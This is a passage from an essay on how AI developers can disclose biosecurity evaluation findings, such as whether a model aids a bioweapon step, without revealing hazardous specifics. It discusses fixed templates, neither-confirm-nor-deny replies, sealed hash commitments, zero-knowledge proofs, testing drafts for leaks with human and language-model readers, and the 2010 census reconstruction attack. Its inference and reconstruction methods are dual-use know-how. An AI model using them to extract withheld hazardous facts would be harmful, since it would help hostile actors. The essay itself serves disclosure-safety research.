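Whether to include human scores is a harder choice. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found Gemini ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though one comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. These scores made the results far more meaningful to the public, and also to anyone wondering whether they still needed a specialist. But the scores were already public, so leaving them out mostly hindered readers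 who didn't have time to look them up.

Incomplete reporting is common outside biology too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for AI models and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. It also found that 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one organisation. If biology is similar, a hostile reader will often have no second score to combine with the first, but the public will also have no independent confirmation of that score.

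A fixed template can separate low-risk details from hazardous ones. The developer would list both kinds before testing the model, publish the low-risk items in every report, and always give the hazardous ones to an independent party. *STREAM (ChemBio)* instead lets the developer decide in each case what is too sensitive, which is more flexible but allows readers to learn from an unusual omission.

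### Neither confirm nor deny

Governments have a standard reply for questions where either answer would give something away. In March 1975, news organisations reported that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, supposedly a private research ship, belonged to the US government. Other stories claimed that the CIA had tried to persuade the media not to publish what they knew. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for the CIA's records of those efforts.

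When a requester asked the CIA for records, the agency refused to tell her whether it had any. It said it could "neither confirm nor deny the existence of the information requested", according to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), the federal office that handles disputes over records requests. Americans still call this a Glomar response, after the ship Glomar Explorer.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), Judge Wright said the refusal was like withholding a document that contained only "yes" or "no". The lower court had relied on secret affidavits, but Wright ruled that the CIA first had to explain its position publicly in as much detail as possible, so that Phillippi could challenge it.

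As with the database owner's refusals, the reply works only if the agency also uses it when it has nothing to hide. Otherwise every refusal would mean "yes". An FBI letter quoted in *Greenspan vs USA* (2025) describes the refusal as a "standard response" that should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist. A reader has reason to believe this only if the FBI sends the same letter whether or not records exist.

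To be consistent, the agency must also refuse many harmless requests. The US Department of Justice acknowledges that, for certain sensitive records, the reply would have to cover a broad range of requests to be effective, and that this would greatly limit public access. In 1986 Congress therefore allowed agencies to treat three narrow categories of law enforcement records as outside the Freedom of Information Act. This protects the secret better, but the person asking may not realise there is anything to challenge.

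The reply also fails if another part of the same organisation gives the answer. The American government at first refused to confirm or deny any involvement with the *Glomar Explorer*, but it had to retreat from this position because of what it disclosed in a Los Angeles tax case. According to the D.C. Circuit's later ruling in *Phillippi v. CIA*, the new Carter administration then stopped refusing to say whether the CIA had records on the project, and in May 1977 it acknowledged the CIA's role. *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), from the American privacy organisation EPIC, reports that the CIA likewise could not refuse to confirm that it had records on drone strikes, because it had already acknowledged having some. EPIC had lost its own case against the National Security Agency because that agency had acknowledged nothing, and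 widespread press reports didn't count as acknowledgement.

For a developer, refusing to confirm or deny works better for questions about individual steps than for the overall verdict. If a journalist asks whether M1 helps with step B, the developer can reply that it never comments on individual steps. It must then give the same reply about every step and every model, even when a truthful "no" would be good publicity, because a single "no" about whether M2 helps with step C would make its next refusal suspicious. Refusing to say whether M1 crosses the threshold would deprive the public of the fact it most needs.

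### Sealed commitments

A developer can also prove later that it recorded a finding on a certain date, without revealing the finding at the time. It does this with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the text can compute the string. With a good modern function, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text, or to find two texts that produce the same string.

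1. The developer writes down its finding and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the hash of the two together, for example on the day it releases the model.
3. Later it gives the finding and the random number to qualified readers.
4. They compute the hash themselves. If it matches the published one, the developer has not changed the finding since that day.

The random number is essential because findings are easy to guess. If the developer publishes only the hash of "yes", anyone can compute the hashes of "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. A longer sentence isn't much safer if it follows a predictable pattern. If it names one of five models, one of six steps and one of four levels, there are only 120 possible sentences, and a computer can hash them all in far less than a second. A random number of 128 binary digits has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values, and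 trying them all at a trillion per second would take about ten billion billion years.

This method stops a developer from quietly revising a prediction or a failed test. It would be especially useful for the scores that *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends setting before an evaluation, since a developer could seal them before testing and open them afterwards. But it can't show that the sealed finding was true or that the test was good.

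It also can't stop a dishonest developer from sealing two opposite findings and later opening whichever suits it. To prevent this, the developer should publish exactly one numbered seal for each model, on a fixed date, and name in advance the person who will open it. Every model needs a seal, because publishing seals only for worrying models would reveal that they were worrying.

The method also has a drawback that ordinary secrecy doesn't, because if a qualified reader leaks both the finding and the random number, anyone can check that the leak is genuine. A hostile reader would have to be more cautious about a leaked memo without a seal, since it might be a forgery.

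### Proving a match without revealing the evidence

Opening a seal reveals the finding to somebody, whereas a zero-knowledge proof convinces another person that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed such a proof for nuclear disarmament in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. An inspector wants to know that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but the country that owns it won't reveal the design.

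The researchers explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number, which is at most 100. If each cup holds 30, she secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob randomly chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both contain 100, so he learns that the cups matched but not that they held 30.

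If the cups held 30 and 40, Alice could prepare buckets of 70 and 60 and hope that Bob paired the 30 with the 70 and the 40 with the 60. He would do so half the time. After ten rounds, with new choices each time, her chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 1,024.

In the warhead version, the inspector sends a beam of neutrons through the object onto a set of detectors. The owner has secretly preloaded the detectors with the negative of the pattern that a genuine warhead produces. If the object matches, the two patterns add up to the same count at every detector, and the inspector sees a blank picture. The inspector also tests a reference warhead, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. The inspector decides which preloaded detectors to use with which object, so the owner can't prepare a special set for a fake. The 2014 paper reports tests of the method in computer simulations.

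A developer could use similar mathematics to prove some narrow claims. In principle, it could prove that a particular model got a certain score on a sealed set of questions without revealing the questions or the model's weights, though this would take a lot of computing for a large model.

A judgement about uplift is much harder to prove this way. The inspector has a genuine warhead to compare with, but nobody has a reference object for "significant help to non-experts". The judgement depends on who took part in a study, what they could have done without the model, and how well a harmless task represents a dangerous one. Experts can disagree about all of these, and a mathematical proof can't settle such disagreements because it can only confirm a calculation.

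Reassuring claims are also hard to establish, because a proof that M1 scored badly would not show that the developer had tried to make it score well. A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence but still reveals the claim. If the harmful information is that M1 helps with step B, proving it without revealing the evidence only gives a hostile reader more reason to believe it.

### One attestation in two formats

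Suppose a developer has drafted this statement:

"After an unscheduled review with two specialists in step B, we found that M1, unlike our other models, raised non-specialists' success from 20 to 70 per cent. We delayed the launch by three weeks to add a filter for step B, and we are withholding our results for that step."

The draft singles out M1 from the developer's other models. The specialists, the filter and the missing results point to step B, and the draft also reveals the size of the effect. The unscheduled review and the delay suggest that the finding was a surprise. Even without the dates, the author could have named any of six steps and, say, any of ten effect sizes, which makes 60 possible messages, or up to 5.9 bits of information.

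A fixed template is probably the best format for a public statement. The developer publishes it on a date set before the test and can change only two entries in response to the finding.

| Field | Entry for M1 | Number of possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | M1, release version | 1 |
| Safeguards during the test | Off | 1 |
| Scope | All of steps A to F | 1 |
| Comparison | Non-specialists with the internet but no AI model | 1 |
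| Verdict | Crosses the threshold | 3 ("below", "cannot rule out", "crosses") |
| Withheld from every report | Results by step, test questions, specialists' fields | 1 |
| Does a reviewer who saw everything agree? | Yes | 2 |

The template allows only six messages, so it can reveal at most 2.6 bits, and none of its entries points to a step. The public still learns the verdict, what the developer compared M1 with, and whether an outsider agrees. It doesn't learn the size of the effect, and companies that supply materials for step B don't learn that they should tighten their checks.

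The other good format is full detail for vetted readers, with a public notice that has the same wording for every model:

"We have given our full report on M1 to the national AI security institute, as we do for every model we release. The report's seal is below."

The institute receives the figures, the reason for the delay, the plan for the filter and the random number that opens the seal. It can then warn the suppliers privately. If they all suddenly introduced checks for step B alone, an observant customer might guess why, so the institute could ask for changes at several steps at once. Because the notice always has the same wording, it reveals nothing about the finding, but the public also cannot tell an alarming report from a reassuring one.

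A developer can publish the completed template and the notice on the same day, which gives the public the verdict and warns the suppliers. Issuing the notice alone would be justified only if the verdict itself were the harmful information, for instance if M1 were the first open-weight model to cross the threshold and anyone could already download it.

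## How can a draft be tested before publication?

An author can choose a careful format and still overlook a clue, because someone who knows the finding can't read the draft as a new reader would. One test is to show the draft to people who don't know the finding and ask what they can infer.

### A test in five steps

Suppose a developer has found that M1 makes step B, one of six, much easier. It wants to publish that M1 crosses its threshold without revealing the step. It could test the draft like this:

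1. The developer lists the facts it wants to protect, such as which step M1 makes easier. It does this before drafting, because an author who makes the list afterwards may include only the facts that the draft already hides.
2. It gives informed outsiders the public record without the draft, and asks how likely they think each possibility is.
3. It gives new readers the same record and the draft, and asks them the same questions. Using new people helps because those who have already given an estimate may be reluctant to change it.
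4. It compares the two groups' answers and asks the second group which passages they relied on.
5. It revises those passages and repeats the test with new readers, since nobody can forget what an earlier draft gave away.

The questions should offer fixed choices, such as "Which of these six steps?", so that nobody has to think up ways to cause harm. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian advise people new to the field against brainstorming new biological threats, even as a red-teaming exercise. Some questions should concern facts the developer doesn't mind revealing. Otherwise, the questionnaire itself will show which facts are sensitive.

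The developer should also write the draft it would have published after the opposite finding, here that M1 helps with step E and not with B. Each test reader receives one of the two versions at random. The figures in this example are invented:

| What the readers received | Average probability they gave to step B |
|---|---|
| Public record only | 25% |
| Record and first draft | 60% |
| Record and first draft, written as if the step were E | 15% |
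| Record and revised draft | 33% |
| Record and revised draft, written as if the step were E | 32% |

The first draft clearly revealed the finding. After the revision, readers gave almost the same answer whichever version they saw, so they learned very little about what the developer had found. Both figures are still above 25 per cent, perhaps because both versions have an introduction that discusses step B at length. That introduction might create an attention hazard, but it doesn't reveal the result. Without the second version, the developer could not have distinguished the effect of the introduction from a leak of the result.

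The developer can also find omissions by comparing the versions. If the developer would have written "we saw no change at step B" after a harmless result, a test reader may not notice that the real draft lacks that sentence, but people who have read the developer's earlier reports might. The random assignment also helps because a test reader who works out "step B" can't be sure that this is the real finding, at least until the developer publishes one of the versions.

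### The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

The US Census Bureau ran a much larger test of the same kind, but after publication. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, assuming that totals are safer to publish than individual records. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption by trying to rebuild the records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables.

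Reconstructing individual records from published census tables is easy for a block with one resident. One table gives the person's race, another their sex and age band, and a third whether they are Hispanic. For larger blocks, a computer searched for a set of records that would produce all the published totals, then checked how different any other solution could be. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the tables. An attacker could confirm this without any secret data. Without two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people in such blocks would have been 14.3 million lower. Test readers therefore need the whole public record, because a small omission could make a draft look much safer than it is.

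The researchers then linked the rebuilt records to commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They inferred each person's race and ethnicity from the linked records and checked the results against the confidential answers.

Critics had already challenged earlier versions of this work, which claimed that an attacker with accurate outside data could re-identify 179 million people, or 58 per cent of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the bureau had not compared its matches with what chance would produce, and likened this omission to running a clinical trial without a control group. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* pointed out that anyone can guess that a person belongs to the majority race of their block. Such a guess, even when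 correct, is not an attack, because a census is supposed to allow such inferences.

Abowd and colleagues added the missing comparison. The table gives the share of inferences that were correct when the attacker used the commercial lists.

| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Everyone matched | Most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| From the rebuilt records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| By guessing the most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
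| By guessing in proportion to the answers in the block | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The critics were right about the national figure, since the attack did slightly worse than guessing the majority. But it worked extremely well on one group. These people lived in blocks whose records the attack had fully rebuilt, differed from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity, and were the only people of their sex and age band there. If one of them had not answered the census, the tables would have contained no record of that person for an attacker to find. The test here, as in the comparison of two drafts, is what changes when the secret changes.

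The 95 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the attack's accuracy. The researchers used the confidential answers to decide who belonged to the exposed group. A real attacker couldn't do that, so he might be right less often about the people he picked out himself.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a different objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. This can't be true of the blocks with a single solution. Across the whole country, Abowd and colleagues calculated that at most about 20 per cent of the rebuilt records could differ from the file behind the tables, with ages grouped into bands. Ruggles replied to another commentator that an investigator would give up on discovering that most of the rebuilt data were wrong. That is a fair point about exact ages, but less convincing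 where the attacker can prove that only one solution exists. (Even there he would meet some deliberate errors, because the bureau had swapped some households between areas before making the tables.)

For an attestation, the specialists are probably the equivalent of the exposed group. If 90 novices learn nothing from a draft but all 10 specialists identify step B, the average hardly changes, so the developer should report the two groups separately.

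### The motivated intruder

Organisations in the UK already test data before releasing it. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells them to consider whether a "motivated intruder" could identify anyone in supposedly anonymous data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and asks people who may know more. An organisation may run the test itself or hire outsiders, who may know of sources and techniques that its staff have missed. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

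Under the guidance, organisations should repeat the assessment as circumstances change. In one example, a public authority answers the same researcher's request for statistics three years running but refuses in the fourth, because the programme now has fewer participants and the press has written about it. An attestation that was safe in March could similarly fail the assessment in May if somebody else has since published a clue about step B.

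The ICO's test needs changes before it can be used on attestations. The ICO doesn't treat an educated guess about someone's identity as a disclosure, even if the guess is correct. But a guess can help a hostile reader, who may start with step B if he sees a 60 per cent chance that it is the right one. An ordinary competent intruder is also too weak a model for an organised group. When the data are valuable, the guidance says to consider intruders with more skill and resources, and that is the version to use here.

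### When to stop revising

The developer should choose a stopping point before the first round, or it will be tempted to stop at whatever result it gets. The ICO asks only that the risk of identification be "sufficiently remote", because zero risk is often impossible. The Census Bureau's later work suggests a more exact standard, which is that an attacker should do little better than guessing. When Abowd and colleagues applied the bureau's 2020 method, which adds random noise, to the 2010 data, the attacker's success rate with the exposed group fell from 95 to about 22 per cent, roughly what he would achieve by guessing in proportion to the answers in the block. Swapping half of all households between areas reduced it only to 76 per cent.

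A developer could stop revising a draft when the answers from its readers and from readers of the opposite version differ by less than, say, five percentage points. It should also require that no reader has found a sound argument for the right answer. One such argument is enough to fail the draft, however small the average difference, because a hostile reader who finds it can pass it on.

The second condition matters most when readers are scarce. Detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of readers who would try step B first requires about 364 people in each group, by the rule of thumb given earlier. No developer will find that many specialists, so developers will learn more from the reasons specialists give for their choices than from group averages.

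Repeating the test also gives a revealing draft more chances to pass by luck. If the draft has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one round, and the author's revisions don't improve it, it has a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of passing at least once in four rounds. If the developer requires the final version to pass twice in a row, that draft has only a 4 per cent chance of passing both times.

Cutting sentences will make some drafts useless before it makes them safe. To check for this, the developer can ask a separate group of ordinary readers what the verdict is, what M1 was compared with, and how sure the developer is. If they can't answer, the developer should change the format, for instance to a fixed template, instead of cutting more.

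Deciding how much detail to give up can be a political choice as well as a technical one, as a dispute over the census shows. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. According to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the bureau must now publish coarser figures or none. A spokesperson said that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, predicted less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both. Bureau officials have since conceded that they will be unable to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

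### Language models as test readers

Human readers are slow and expensive, and each can read a draft for the first time only once. A language model can start every session with no memory of the last, so a developer could test fifty versions of a draft in an afternoon. Hostile readers may well use models too, and the ICO lists chatbots among the sources an intruder might consult.

A model used to test a draft may refuse to answer questions about biological weapons. The developer must treat a refusal as a missing answer, not as a sign that the draft is safe. Replacing the biology with neutral labels should make refusals rarer, but it also prevents the model from applying the specialist knowledge that a real reader would use.

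Even a model that does not refuse the task may miss inferences that depend on things people learn only by working in a laboratory. Fifty runs of one model share the same blind spots, so they are not equivalent to fifty independent readers. A developer could estimate how much the model misses by planting clues in harmless documents and counting how many it finds.

An evaluator that sends its draft to a hosted model puts the draft, and perhaps the list of protected facts, on another company's computers. Large developers can use their own models internally, and smaller organisations can run an open-weight model on their own machines, though it may be less capable. Models are probably most useful in the early rounds. The author needs to revise if a model works out step B, but people still have to test a draft that passes.

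### Ten organisations with the same finding

A careful review inside one organisation protects step B only if every other organisation that knows about it is equally careful. Suppose ten bodies hold the same finding, which is in fact too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 65 per cent

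Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even when everyone means well, because the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn newcomers to biosecurity about the same problem and advise them to ask others before publishing even a blog post. If twenty-four people discover a hazard and keep quiet, the twenty-fifth can still spread it irreversibly.

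Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the group share its reasoning, that each member allow for the possibility of being the most optimistic, or that everyone accept a common decision. Voting works well in the example because the chance that at least six of the ten make the same mistake independently is only about 1 in 6,800. The chance would be much higher if they all relied on the same faulty checklist, since their errors would then coincide. Giving every body a veto would make the group too cautious. If each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless statement, the group would block 65 per cent of such statements.

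The strongest objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, and that much progress came from people who defied their peers. They reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember than the failures. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on the concession.

For attestations, it may be best to limit what the group decides. It seems reasonable for the group to decide whether to publish a detail such as step B, which the finder can still report privately to officials. A vote would be a bad way to decide whether to publish the overall verdict, because several voters might be developers that would prefer not to publish it.

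### A register of past statements

If ten organisations each publish a different clue, the clues together can also reveal step B, even if each organisation judged its own draft correctly. A reviewer can read what the others have published, but may not know which of their statements come from the same test or what they plan to publish next.

A shared confidential register could fill this gap. For each statement, it would record the date, the model, the protected facts it bears on and the test it was based on. In the earlier example of three clues about step C, the university could have learned from the register that two statements already pointed to step C and that they came from separate tests.

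The register would also be very useful to a hostile reader, because it would list the sensitive facts and the statements that point to them. Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information in order to discuss it can itself be hazardous. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people who want advice on a hazard to leave the sensitive details out of forms and emails. If ten organisations each gave four people access to the register, the chance of a leak would be about one in three, as in the earlier example of 40 vetted readers.

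A safer design would store the information separately. Everyone could share a list of the statements, with dates and model names, because these are already public. Each organisation would keep its own list of protected facts, and a small independent office would hold the links between the two and check drafts on request. The office's answers could also reveal protected facts. If it objected only to drafts that mention a sensitive step, an organisation could submit six drafts, one for each step, and learn which step was sensitive. The office would also be an attractive target for a state programme, so it should keep its files offline and delete entries that no longer matter. While only a few organisations publish such statements, a phone call between their reviewers might achieve most of the same benefit and leave much less information to steal.

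### Who reads drafts now?

Some authors already show drafts to outsiders. Anthropic had two experts review its threat report before releasing it in September 2026: Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Volz quotes both on how serious the findings were but does not mention what Anthropic asked them to check. The published report identified at least one biological agent, although Anthropic had said it was withholding the specific agents involved. A reader with a list of protected facts would probably have noticed this, so the reviewers may have had a different task, or the wording may have changed after they saw it.

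Reviewers can also add information through their public comments. Anthropic said it could not tell whether the research was legitimate, but Weber described the cases as the work of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". He may have drawn his own conclusion from the report, but outsiders can't tell whether he had seen more evidence than they had. A thorough test would give readers the reviewers' planned comments along with the draft.

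Existing guidance is more helpful for choosing topics than for checking sentences. In May 2024, Bakerlee and Alexanian thought it was generally safe to discuss what language models could then reveal about well-known biological weapons, including published ways of measuring this ability, but that information about models' ability to invent new weapons might be hazardous. An author can use this distinction to decide which drafts to check most closely, but two drafts on the same safe topic can reveal very different amounts.

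### What nobody has tried

No developer or evaluator seems to have published a test of this kind for an attestation about AI and biology. It is unclear how often such drafts reveal more than intended, or whether volunteers' estimates resemble those of a hostile reader. It may also be difficult to find specialists who don't already know some of the unpublished results, since many of those who understand the subject best advise developers or evaluators.

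Researchers could begin with old system cards and harmless facts that came out later, such as which outside evaluator had tested a model or how long the testing took. They would give readers only what was public on the day of release, ask them to infer the missing fact, and compare the answers with the later disclosure. The readers would have to be people who had not followed the news, or language models trained before the disclosure, because a newer model's training data might include the answer.
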